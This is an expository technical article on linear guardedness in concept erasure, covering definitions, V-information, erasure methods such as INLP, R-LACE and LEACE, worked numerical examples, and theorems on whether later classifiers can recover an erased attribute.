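# Linear guardedness: when no linear classifier can recover an erased concept

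## Representations, concepts and predictors that ignore their input

Linear guardedness is a machine learning criterion for when information about an attribute, such as a person's gender, counts as removed from the numbers a model computes. It is met when no linear predictor that reads those numbers can guess the attribute better than a predictor that ignores them. Researchers use it to judge concept erasure, which edits a model's internal numbers to remove one attribute while preserving as much of the rest as possible. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) gave a first formal definition in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an eraser of the same name, extended that definition to a large class of error measures and proved that it can be checked by comparing a few averages.

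### Representations and what they encode

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or an X-ray image, into an ordered list of numbers, then computes further lists from it layer by layer. Each of these lists is a representation of the input, written X and usually also called an embedding. A second, much smaller program can take X and produce a prediction Ŷ, for instance that a film review is favourable. The individual numbers in X seldom have a clear meaning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that single units often respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. Deleting one number therefore usually won't remove a concept such as gender.

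Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Erasure needs a narrower definition, because an eraser learns what to remove from labelled examples. Here a concept Z is an attribute with labels, such as gender, part of speech, or the presence of a medical device in a scan. The label is 0 or 1 when there are two classes. For more classes, it is usually a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the true class and 0 elsewhere. For example, if the classes are noun, verb and adjective, in that order, the label for "verb" is (0, 1, 0).

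*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) separates three things people may mean when they say that a representation "encodes" a concept. In the strict sense, a representation X encodes a concept Z if they share any statistical information, regardless of who could extract it. Z is decodable if a reader from some chosen family can predict it from X to within a set error. Z is used if changing it changes what the model outputs. The paper proves that a concept can be encoded without being decodable, and decodable without being used. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give an example of encoding without decodability in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An intercepted encrypted message contains a great deal of information about the sender's plans, but a reader who cannot break the cipher gets almost none of it.

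Linear guardedness concerns whether linear predictors, a rather weak class, can decode a concept from a representation X. There is some evidence for focusing on this class. Many concepts seem to lie along a direction in the space of representations, so that a weighted sum of the components of X tracks how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues cite the success of linear probes (linear predictors trained to detect a concept in representations) across many models. They also list counterexamples, and treat the idea that concepts lie along directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

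### Why remove a concept

Fairness is the oldest motive for erasing concepts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés and instructed them not to discriminate. When the prompts included realistic details such as a company's name and culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. The models also inferred race from college affiliations, so removing names from the résumés would not have solved the problem. Karvonen and Marks then edited the directions for race and gender inside open models such as Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B, and the differences fell, typically to under 1%. This is evidence that editing representations can change decisions, but it does not test guardedness, because the study measured hiring outcomes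 and not whether a new predictor could still recover race from the edited representations.

Privacy raises that second question. Hospitals increasingly share embeddings of scans instead of the scans. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies chest X-ray embeddings that a hospital releases so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. That diagnosis is the task label, W. The embeddings also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, and hence a past invasive treatment. A participating hospital that knows which of its own patients had tubes could train a predictor on their embeddings and apply it to the embeddings that other hospitals share. The data holder therefore wants assurance about predictors that other people have yet to train.

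The remaining large use of erasure is scientific, to test whether a model relies on a concept. A probe that finds part of speech in a model's representations does not show that the model relies on it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) makes the same point about medical-imaging models, where treating probe accuracy as a measure of importance yields false positives. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes the concept from the representation, runs the rest of the model, and looks for a drop in performance. Barez and colleagues warn against reading the result too simply. An unchanged score does not prove that the model ignored the concept, because a redundant copy may survive elsewhere, and a drop is hard to interpret if the eraser also damaged other concepts. Because the experiment depends on the quality of the erasure, it needs a definition of "removed".

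Erasure should remove a concept while keeping the other information in the representations. Replacing every representation with a row of zeros removes gender perfectly, but it also removes everything else. *MUtE* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between privacy (little information left about the concept) and utility (much left about the rest). Linear guardedness addresses only privacy.

### Linear predictors and their losses

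A linear predictor computes one score per class using b + Wx, where x is one value of the representation, b is a list of constants and W, in this formula only, is a matrix of weights. With two classes, a single score s = b + w·x is enough, and the predictor predicts "yes" when s is above zero.

A log-linear model turns scores into probabilities using softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For a single score s, this reduces to the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example of a film review described by six features, such as the numbers of positive and negative words. The weighted sum is 0.833, which the sigmoid converts into a 70% probability that the review is positive.

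A loss measures how bad a prediction is, given the true label. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. If the review above is positive, the loss is −log 0.70, about 0.36; if it is negative, the loss is −log 0.30, about 1.2. These values use natural logarithms, so they are in nats, and another base would change only the unit. Squared loss is the squared difference between the score and the label, which is 0 or 1. Hinge loss for a true "yes" is 1 − s when the score s is below 1 and zero otherwise; for a true "no", it is 1 + s when s is above −1 and zero otherwise. The error rate averages a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, so it equals one minus the accuracy.

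The first three losses are convex and the error rate is not. A loss is convex in the score if, for any two scores, the loss at their average is no greater than the average of their losses. Suppose the true answer is "yes" and take the scores −3 and 1, whose average is −1:

| Loss when the answer is "yes" | At −3 | At 1 | Average of the two | At the average score, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.05 | 0.31 | 1.68 | 1.31 |
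| Squared | 16 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Hinge | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Error | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Averaging the scores makes the result worse only in the last row, where one of the two original answers was right and the averaged answer is wrong.

Practitioners like convex losses because they are easy to minimize. When the score is linear in the weights, a convex loss has no local minima above the global minimum, so gradient descent ends up at the lowest achievable loss, as Jurafsky and Martin explain for logistic regression. For guardedness, Jensen's inequality for convex functions matters more than ease of training, because it lets a proof replace the scores within each class by their average.

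### The baseline: a constant predictor

A constant predictor gives the same output for every input. The software library scikit-learn provides one as a baseline in its *DummyClassifier*. In the documentation's example, the four labels are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the classifier always answers 1, so its accuracy is 75%. Reaching 75% accuracy on such data therefore doesn't show that the inputs help predict the labels.

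What is the best a constant can do under cross-entropy? Let a share q of the examples be "yes", and let the predictor always give "yes" the probability p. Its expected loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q: the best constant states the class frequencies. With two equally common classes the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 nats. With a 70/30 split it is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats. Overconfidence costs something even for a constant, and always giving 90% to the common class would raise the loss to 0.765. *LEACE* calls the lowest expected loss that a constant can reach the trivially attainable loss. Every loss has its own:

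| Best constant predictor | Classes 50/50 | Classes 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.611 |
| Squared loss | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Hinge loss | 1 | 0.6 |
| Error rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% |

A linear predictor with zero weights outputs only b, so linear predictors can always match this baseline. Xu and colleagues use the term "optional ignorance" for the general requirement that a family of predictors include ones that ignore the input. The best linear predictor therefore never has a higher expected loss than the best constant, though it may have a lower one.

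A component of X can reduce a predictor's loss without improving its accuracy. Suppose that 70% of examples are "yes" overall, and that one component of X splits them into two equal halves, with 85% "yes" in one and 55% in the other. The best guess is "yes" in both halves, so using this component cannot raise accuracy above 70%. But a log-linear model that uses it to assign the right probability in each half reduces cross-entropy from 0.611 to about 0.555 nats, a leak that an audit of accuracy alone would miss.

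### Averages, covariance and independence

Four examples, each represented by a single number, illustrate the three remaining statistical terms. The two examples with Z = 1 have the values 3 and 5, and the two with Z = 0 have the values 1 and 3.

The class-conditional mean is the average representation within one class, here 4 for Z = 1 and 2 for Z = 0. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The covariance of X and Z is 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is positive because X is higher on average when Z = 1. When X has many components and Z is one-hot, the cross-covariance matrix is the table of covariances between each component of X and each component of Z.

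Statistical independence is stricter than zero covariance. X and Z are independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other, as would happen if both classes contained the same two values, 1 and 5. If instead the class Z = 1 has the values 1 and 5 while the class Z = 0 has 3 and 3, both class means are 3 and the covariance is zero. But X and Z are not independent, because X is 3 only when Z = 0.

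### The criterion in one sentence

A representation X linearly guards a concept Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. The altered four-example data meet this condition, which the 2023 proof shows is equivalent to the classes having equal means. They also illustrate that guardedness depends on the family of predictors, the class of losses and the data used to compute the expected loss.

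In the altered data, checking whether the value differs from 3 identifies Z every time, but the criterion does not count this rule because it is not linear. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, regard this as the basic shortcoming of linear methods and aim for full independence instead. They say earlier nonlinear erasers remove more in practice but offer limited assurance that the concept is gone.

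The definition is broader in the losses it covers. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that it includes every convex loss, so it rules out much more than a failed attempt with one logistic regression. It doesn't cover the error rate, so a linear classifier can still make fewer errors than the best constant. In the altered data, predicting "yes" above a cut-off of 4 gets three of the four examples right, while the best constant gets two.

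The data may be the easiest part to overlook, because "expected loss" is an average over a population that the sentence doesn't specify. An eraser estimates its averages from a sample. He and colleagues note that its guarantee holds on that sample but not necessarily on unseen cases. Even when the guarantee holds for all patients taken together, it can fail among those who share a diagnosis.

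## From retrained classifiers to the first formal definition, 2016 to 2022

Linear concept removal dates from 2016, six years before *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* defined guardedness in terms of information. In the meantime, researchers usually considered a concept erased when a newly trained classifier could no longer predict it. The weaknesses of these tests help explain the form of the definition.

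### Training a new classifier as the test

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used differences between word embeddings, such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", to find a gender direction. They then set the component of neutral words along that direction to zero. This guarantees removal only along a direction chosen in advance. After Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed ten such hand-picked directions in *Null It Out*, a linear classifier still told male-biased from female-biased words with 80.7% accuracy. The two groups were the same size, so guessing would get 50%.

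Other researchers built the test into training. A model learns its main task alongside an adversary, a second classifier that learns to predict the concept from X, and training changes X so that the adversary does badly. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that even when the adversary fails, a new classifier of the same design can often extract the attribute. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, reported an extreme case. They trained the language model BERT to predict people's professions from short biographies, with an adversary for gender. By the end of training the adversary's accuracy was close to chance, yet new classifiers recovered gender with over 99% accuracy.

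Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, fits a new linear classifier in each round to predict Z from X, then removes from every representation the component along the classifier's weight vector w. This makes w·x zero for every example, so that classifier can no longer predict Z. Other directions may still carry the same concept, so the next round fits another classifier to what is left, and the process ends when no further classifier can be trained. On GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier from 100% to 49.3%.

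Ravfogel and colleagues also defined the goal in the 2020 paper, calling a set of vectors linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict Z from them more accurately than guessing the majority class. Almost no dataset with two equally common classes meets this definition. A linear classifier can assign one example at the outer edge of the data, such as the one with the highest value when X is a single number, to its correct class and everything else to the opposite class, which gets one more than half the dataset right. Only ties at the edge can prevent this. INLP tests whether the usual training procedure produces a classifier that beats guessing, which is a much looser criterion.

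INLP can take many rounds. *LEACE* tested it on BERT representations labelled with 18 part-of-speech tags. A linear classifier for 18 classes has 18 weight vectors, so each round can remove 18 directions. Twenty rounds cut the rank of the representations (the number of independent directions they span) by 360, and a classifier still did better than the majority baseline. The eraser introduced in *LEACE* cut the rank by 17. The two erasers also gave different results when used to erase part of speech from one layer at a time. INLP did the most damage to BERT's word predictions at layer 6, and the newer eraser at layer 11. Because INLP removed hundreds of directions, it is hard to attribute its result to part of speech.

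Linear adversarial erasure, or R-LACE, replaces the successive rounds with a single optimization, set up as a minimax game. The quantity at stake is the total loss of a linear predictor,

Σ loss(z, w·Px),

where the sum runs over the examples and P is a projection that removes a fixed number of directions. Training changes w to lower this loss and P to raise it. For squared loss, Ravfogel and colleagues solved the game exactly. With centred data, removing one suitable direction raises the predictor's lowest possible average loss to the variance of Z, which is the trivially attainable squared loss. So in this special case, their criterion was already that no linear predictor beats a constant.

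They had no such formula for logistic regression, and the alternating updates did not converge smoothly. So they regularly froze P, trained w to convergence, and measured its accuracy on a development set (examples set aside for such checks). They stopped when accuracy fell to the majority baseline, which means they used accuracy to decide that gender was gone, even though the optimization used a loss.

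The results on BERT's representations of the biographies show how much two erasers that pass this test can differ:

| Eraser | Directions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Majority guess | – | 53.5% | 30.0% |

Two of the gender figures are slightly below the majority guess. The best linear classifier does at least as well as a constant guess, so these figures describe only the classifiers that training produced, and a better one may exist. Such tests are weak in general because failing to predict the concept with some linear classifiers is only indirect evidence about the ones nobody tried.

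### Ending perfect separation

*Obstructing Classification via Projection* (Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues, 2021) uses a geometric criterion that covers every linear classifier at once. It treats a concept as easy to classify if its two classes are strictly linearly separable, meaning that some hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) has all examples of one class on one side and all examples of the other class on the other, with none on the hyperplane itself. Erasure succeeds when no such hyperplane exists.

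Equivalently, two classes are strictly separable exactly when their convex hulls have no point in common. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Suppose the class Z = 1 has the points (0, 1) and (4, 1), and the class Z = 0 has (1, 0) and (5, 0). Their convex hulls are horizontal segments at different heights, so a line halfway between them separates the classes. Projecting vertically drops the second coordinate. The class Z = 1 then has the values 0 and 4, and the class Z = 0 has 1 and 5. Their hulls are now the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 1 to 5, which overlap, so the classes are no longer strictly linearly separable.

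One projection is always enough to do this for a single concept. Projecting along the line that joins a point in one hull to a point in the other sends both points to the same place, so the hulls meet. The main theorem of Haghighatkhah and colleagues addresses the harder task of also keeping other properties separable. It covers k yes-or-no properties, each strictly separable, in a space of at least k dimensions. If the points are in general position (free of coincidences such as three points on one line) and all 2<sup>k</sup> combinations of labels occur in the data, a single projection can end the strict separability of one property while preserving given separating hyperplanes for all the others.

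An example with two properties shows why the combinations matter. Suppose we want to erase gender, and a hyperplane separates nurses from people in other jobs. The segment from a female nurse to a woman in another job crosses the hyperplane at a point in the women's hull, and the segment from a male nurse to a man in another job crosses it at a point in the men's hull. Projecting along the line through these two points makes the hulls meet. The line lies within the hyperplane, so the projection moves nobody across it and nurses remain separable from everyone else. The argument fails if the data contain no male nurses. The paper constructs datasets that lack just one combination, in which any single projection that keeps the other properties separable also leaves the unwanted one separable.

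Guardedness requires the classes' convex hulls to overlap, because a linear predictor easily beats a constant on strictly separated classes, but overlap alone is a very weak definition of erasure. Suppose 10,000 examples are split evenly between two classes, with X = 1 whenever Z = 1 and X = −1 whenever Z = 0. If one example of the class Z = 0 is moved from −1 to 1, the hulls share the point 1, so the classes are no longer strictly separable. But a cut-off at zero still classifies 9,999 of the 10,000 examples correctly, and a log-linear model can bring its cross-entropy down to about 0.001 nats, compared with 0.693 for the best constant.

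Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) write in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that guaranteeing one misclassified example is "by far not sufficient for linear guarding", and argue that an eraser must also take account of points deep inside each class's convex hull. They require that no linear classifier "significantly" outperform guessing the majority class, but they set no threshold. They therefore judge a projection by how many errors the best linear classifier makes afterwards.

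Guaranteeing many errors is difficult. One of their two methods, based on a multidimensional version of the median, guarantees at least n/(d + 1) errors when each class has n points in d dimensions. With 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, that is 25 errors among 15,000 words, so a classifier could still be 99.8% accurate. They also prove that for some datasets no single projection can force more than a constant multiple of n/d errors. These are worst cases, and projection forces many more errors on real embeddings, but a guarantee for all data required a measure other than accuracy.

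In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already considered choosing the projection that maximizes the lowest objective value a support vector machine (a type of linear classifier) can reach. The objective is the average hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. This is close to the R-LACE game. It replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a linear classifier can separate the classes with a convex loss, though they do not compare that loss with the loss of a constant predictor.

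### Measuring the information a predictor can use

The standard measure of how much X reveals about Z is mutual information. It starts from the entropy of the labels,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is also the trivially attainable cross-entropy. Mutual information is the amount by which cross-entropy falls when a predictor may use X in any way whatsoever. It is zero only when X and Z are independent.

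Ravfogel and colleagues considered defining guardedness as zero mutual information but rejected this as too strong for their purpose. They wanted a criterion for linear predictors, and mutual information reflects every pattern in X, including those no linear predictor can use. It is also notoriously hard to estimate when X has many dimensions, as Xu and colleagues point out.

Their alternative, V-information, restricts the predictors to a chosen family V. Its construction has three steps:

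1. The conditional V-entropy, H<sub>V</sub>(Z | X), is the lowest expected cross-entropy that predictors in V can reach when they see X.
2. The V-entropy, H<sub>V</sub>(Z), is the lowest expected cross-entropy they can reach without seeing X.
3. The V-information from X to Z is the difference, I<sub>V</sub>(X → Z) = H<sub>V</sub>(Z) − H<sub>V</sub>(Z | X).

"Lowest" includes values that predictors can approach arbitrarily closely but not reach. For log-linear models, H<sub>V</sub>(Z) is the entropy H(Z), because the constants b can reproduce any class frequencies. V-information is then H(Z), the lowest cross-entropy without X, minus the lowest cross-entropy with X.

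Xu and colleagues prove that V-information is never negative, since V includes predictors that ignore X, and that it is zero when X and Z are independent. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If V instead contains predictors that output a normal distribution of fixed width, centred on a linear function of X, V-information is the amount of variance that a linear regression explains.

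### A worked example

Take twelve examples, each represented by a single number:

| Value of X | Examples with Z = 1 | Examples with Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |

Half of the examples have Z = 1, so H<sub>V</sub>(Z) is 0.693 nats. To find H<sub>V</sub>(Z | X), we need the log-linear model, with score b + wx, that has the lowest cross-entropy. Setting the derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to b and w to zero gives two conditions. The twelve predicted probabilities must add up to 6, the number of examples with Z = 1. The products of each probability and its value of X must add up to 2, the sum of X over those six examples.

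The values b = 0 and w = log 3 meet both conditions. They give probabilities of 0.25 at −1, 0.5 at 0, and 0.75 at 1. Since cross-entropy is convex in b and w, this is the minimum. At −1, two examples have a loss of 1.386 and two have 0.288. The four examples at 0 each have a loss of 0.693, and the four at 1 each have 0.288. The average is 0.606, so

I<sub>V</sub>(X → Z) = 0.693 − 0.606 = 0.087 nats.

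An unrestricted predictor could do much better by predicting "no" at 0, "yes" at 1, and 50% at −1. Only the four examples at −1 would have any loss, and the average loss would be 0.231, which makes the mutual information 0.462 nats. The log-linear model can't match this because its probability can only rise or only fall as X increases, while the true share of "yes" falls from one half to zero and then rises to one.

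Two changes to the data show how the measures differ. The first swaps the labels of a Z = 0 example at X = −1 and a Z = 1 example at X = 1, so that both values of X have three "yes" and one "no". The second keeps the new labels and replaces X with its square.

| Data | Best log-linear cross-entropy | V-information | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.606 | 0.087 | 0.462 |
| Two labels swapped | 0.693 | 0 | 0.318 |
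| Two labels swapped, X squared | 0.375 | 0.318 | 0.318 |

After the swap, the best log-linear model gives every example a probability of 0.5. The mutual information between X and the label is still 0.318 nats, because examples at 0 are always labelled "no" and examples at the other values are usually labelled "yes". This representation would therefore fail a criterion of zero mutual information, although no log-linear model can gain anything from it. An eraser limited to linear projections could meet that criterion only by mapping every example to the same number.

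Squaring X maps −1 and 1 to the same value, so a log-linear model can then use all the information X carries about the concept. This raises the V-information from zero to 0.318 nats. Processing X can never increase mutual information, by the data processing inequality. V-information does not obey that inequality, which is why a later classifier's output can sometimes reveal a concept that is guarded in its input.

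### Guardedness as small V-information

In October 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues turned this measure into a definition. Let h be an eraser, Z a concept with two classes, and ε (epsilon) a small positive number that sets the tolerance. Then h ε-guards X with respect to Z over the family V if

I<sub>V</sub>(h(X) → Z) < ε.

Guardedness is called log-linear when V is the family of log-linear models. V-information is never negative, so no eraser can satisfy the strict inequality when ε is zero. Perfect guardedness means zero V-information, which satisfies the inequality for every positive ε.

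This definition takes expectations over the whole population from which the examples come, which nobody can compute. The paper therefore adds an empirical version, which gives each of the N examples in a dataset equal weight 1/N and requires the dataset's V-information to be below ε. The twelve-example calculation uses this version. A dataset is log-linearly guarded if no log-linear model does better than the best constant. The paper leaves open how closely the empirical version approximates the population version.

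This definition has two practical advantages over the accuracy criterion of 2020. A finite dataset can satisfy it perfectly, as the swapped labels show, whereas one example at the edge is enough to violate the older criterion. It is also easier to check, because gradient descent can approach the lowest cross-entropy on a given dataset, but finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is generally much harder computationally. If training stops too early, however, the measured loss is too high and the estimated V-information too low, which can make a concept look guarded when it is not.

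The tolerance ε needs care, because a small amount of V-information can allow a large gain in accuracy. In the original twelve examples, the V-information is 0.087 nats, so the data count as guarded if ε is 0.1. But a linear classifier that predicts "yes" above a cut-off of 0.5 gets ten of the twelve right, while the best constant guess gets six. The paper therefore also defines a version of guardedness based on accuracy.

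Ravfogel and colleagues did not propose a new erasure method with their definition. They used R-LACE in their experiments and described existing linear methods as approximations to log-linear guardedness. On the guarded data, their log-linear models reached at most 2% above majority accuracy, which is close to guardedness but does not prove it. The definition also covered only cross-entropy, and checking whether data met it still required training a predictor.

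## Whether a later classifier can recover a guarded concept

People usually act on the output of a classifier that reads a representation, such as a profession predicted from a biography, rather than on the representation itself. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues assumed in 2020 that guarding the representation would also guard this output. They reasoned that because the last layer of a neural classifier is linear, it cannot use gender if linear predictors cannot recover gender from the layer's input. Several later studies of language models relied on the same argument.

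Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) pointed out a flaw in guardedness in the first version of the paper that defined it, *Linear Guardedness and its Implications*. A linear layer only computes scores. The classifier then turns them into probabilities with a softmax, or picks the label with the highest score, and neither step is linear. So even if X guards Z, the predicted label Ŷ alone might reveal Z. Whether it does depends on the number of labels the classifier can predict and on the family of predictors that the guarantee covers.

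### Why the data processing inequality does not settle it

For mutual information there is no such risk. The predicted label is a function of the representation, Ŷ = t(X), and the data processing inequality gives

I(t(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z).

To see why, take any predictor f whose input is t(X). Applying t and then f gives a predictor whose input is X and whose loss is the same. If every predictor is allowed, this combined one is too, so predicting from X can always do at least as well as predicting from t(X).

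V-information restricts predictors to a family V, and the combined predictor may fall outside V. That is why squaring X could raise the V-information in the twelve-example data. Xu and colleagues regard such violations of the inequality as a strength of their measure, because the layers of a neural network also make information easier to use, by computing features that let a simple classifier predict the answer.

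This suggests that a proof of safety would need V to contain every combination of the task classifier with a later predictor from V. Under that condition, predictors in V cannot recover more about the concept from Ŷ than from X.

### The binary theorem

Log-linear models do not meet this requirement, even when the task has only two labels. Suppose the task classifier answers "yes" when θ·x + φ is above zero. A log-linear model that takes this answer as input gives one probability for every x on the "yes" side of the hyperplane and another for every x on the "no" side. Its output is therefore a step function of x, whereas the output of a log-linear model applied directly to x changes gradually.

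Ravfogel and colleagues therefore proved their theorem for a family of step functions, the discretised log-linear models V<sub>δ</sub>. Each model computes an ordinary log-linear probability for one of the classes, then replaces it with a fixed number δ if it is at least one half and with 1 − δ otherwise. With δ = 0.75, for example, the model can only output 75% or 25%.

The theorem concerns a concept with two classes and a linear task classifier with two labels. If the V<sub>δ</sub>-information from X to Z is below ε, then so is the V<sub>δ</sub>-information from Ŷ to Z.

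The proof checks every discretised model that reads Ŷ. Code Ŷ as 0 or 1, and let the later model's score be β + αŶ. This score has only two possible values, β and α + β, which leaves four cases:

| Score when Ŷ = 0 | Score when Ŷ = 1 | The combined predictor, as a function of X |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Always δ |
| Negative | Negative | Always 1 − δ |
| Negative | Positive | δ on the "yes" side of the task classifier's hyperplane, 1 − δ on the other |
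| Positive | Negative | 1 − δ on the "yes" side, δ on the other |

All four combined predictors are themselves discretised log-linear models of X. The first two ignore X, and the other two reuse the task classifier's hyperplane, in the last case with its signs reversed. Any loss that is achievable by reading Ŷ is therefore achievable by reading X:

H<sub>Vδ</sub>(Z | X) ≤ H<sub>Vδ</sub>(Z | Ŷ).

Subtracting each side from H<sub>Vδ</sub>(Z), the lowest loss without any input, gives

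I<sub>Vδ</sub>(Ŷ → Z) ≤ I<sub>Vδ</sub>(X → Z) < ε.

The proof also assumes that no example lies exactly on the hyperplane. The task classifier labels such an example "no", but a discretised model with the same hyperplane assigns it δ, the value for examples on the "yes" side. The third case would therefore misplace it.

The premise of this theorem is a condition on accuracy. Let δ be above one half. A discretised model then has a loss of −log δ for each right guess and −log(1 − δ) for each wrong one. If the best linear classifier has accuracy a and the best constant guess has accuracy m, the information is

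I<sub>Vδ</sub>(X → Z) = (a − m) log(δ / (1 − δ)).

The theorem applies when no linear classifier is much more accurate than guessing the majority class. As with the 2020 definition, some linear classifier will almost always do at least slightly better than guessing when the two classes are equally common. But one more correct answer among N examples raises accuracy by only 1/N, which is negligible in a large dataset, so the premise can hold approximately.

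### Four corners

Ravfogel and colleagues found that predictions can fully reveal the concept when the task has more than two labels. Their counterexample places data in the four quadrants of a plane. A minimal version has one example at each of the points (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The concept Z is 1 when the product of the two coordinates is positive and 0 when it is negative.

The class Z = 1 then contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the class Z = 0 contains (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both classes have an average of (0, 0). *LEACE* later proved that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when its class means are equal, so no log-linear model of X has a lower cross-entropy than a constant prediction, whose cross-entropy is 0.693 nats.

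Now take a task classifier with four labels and these weight vectors, where α is any positive number:

- label 1: α(1, 1)
- label 2: α(−1, 1)
- label 3: α(−1, −1)
- label 4: α(1, −1)

Each weight vector points into one quadrant. The scores, with α = 1, are:

| Corner | Z | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
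| (−1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The predicted label identifies the corner, and the corner determines Z. A second linear classifier that takes the one-hot label as input can therefore recover Z without error, using a weight of 1 for labels 1 and 3 and a weight of −1 for labels 2 and 4.

A linear classifier cannot recover the concept from the four scores, because each column of scores averages zero within both classes and any linear function of the scores is also a linear function of X. The softmax probabilities do leak the concept. At the corner (1, 1), the softmax gives label 1 a probability of 0.78 when α = 1 and 0.995 when α = 3. Even at α = 1, the combined probability of labels 1 and 3 is 0.79 at the corners where Z = 1 and 0.21 at the others, so a linear classifier can separate the classes from the probabilities. *LEACE* acknowledges this kind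 of leak in a footnote and correctly adds that a classifier stacked on softmax probabilities is no longer a linear setup. The equal-means theorem therefore does not cover it.

Three labels are enough to recover Z completely if the task classifier can also use constants. Suppose the first label has the score x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, the second has −x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, and the third has a constant score of 1. The first label then has the highest score at (1, 1), the second at (−1, −1), and the third at the other two corners. Two labels are not enough, because the classes would have to be strictly linearly separable, and classes with the same mean never are.

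### Where the binary theorem does not apply

Two labels can still reveal part of Z. For example, the rule "yes if x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> is above 1" outputs "yes" at (1, 1) and "no" at the other three corners. As a prediction of Z, it is right at three of the four corners, while the best constant prediction is right at two.

The same data therefore satisfy guardedness for cross-entropy but fail it for discretised models. With δ = 0.75, this rule has an average loss of 0.562 nats, compared with 0.837 for the best constant in the discretised family and 0.693 for the best ordinary log-linear model. The log-linear model's probability must keep rising as x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> rises, so a confident correct prediction at (1, 1) brings a confident wrong one at (−1, −1). The discretised model gives "yes" a probability of 25% at all three corners where it predicts "no", which limits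 the loss from its one mistake.

Suppose the rule is a task classifier and someone sees only its answer. Z must be 1 after a "yes", and is 1 with probability 1/3 after a "no". A log-linear model that reads this answer can bring its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to 0.477 nats. The binary prediction therefore contains 0.216 nats of information about a concept that log-linear models cannot detect in X.

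| What the predictor reads | Information for log-linear models | Information for discretised models, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.275 |
| The two-label prediction | 0.216 | 0.275 |
| The four-label prediction | 0.693 | 0.549 |

The right-hand column agrees with the theorem, since the two-label prediction reveals no more than X does. But the bound is of little use here because X already reveals a good deal to discretised models. So the theorem does not protect every representation with equal class means. Equal means give a linear score the same average in both classes, as He and colleagues note, but that average does not determine how many examples in each class score above a decision threshold.

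Ravfogel and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the 2022 version that, in the binary case, an additional linear layer cannot recover the concept. They qualified this claim in the version published in July 2023 by adding "under certain assumptions".

### The general theorem

The four corners are a special case of a theorem about Voronoi regions. These regions divide the space of representations by assigning each point to the nearest of K chosen centres, so their boundaries are flat. The theorem assumes that the space can be divided into K Voronoi regions so that all examples in a region have the same value of Z. A log-linear classifier with K labels can then identify each example's region, and its predictions reveal Z completely, even if X linearly guards Z.

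A short calculation shows why a linear classifier can find the nearest centre. The squared distance from x to a centre c is

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖².

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre is the one with the highest value of 2c·x − ‖c‖². This score is linear in x, with weights 2c and constant −‖c‖². If the classifier multiplies all its scores by a large enough α, the softmax gives the correct region a probability close to 1. A second linear classifier then only has to map each region to its value of Z.

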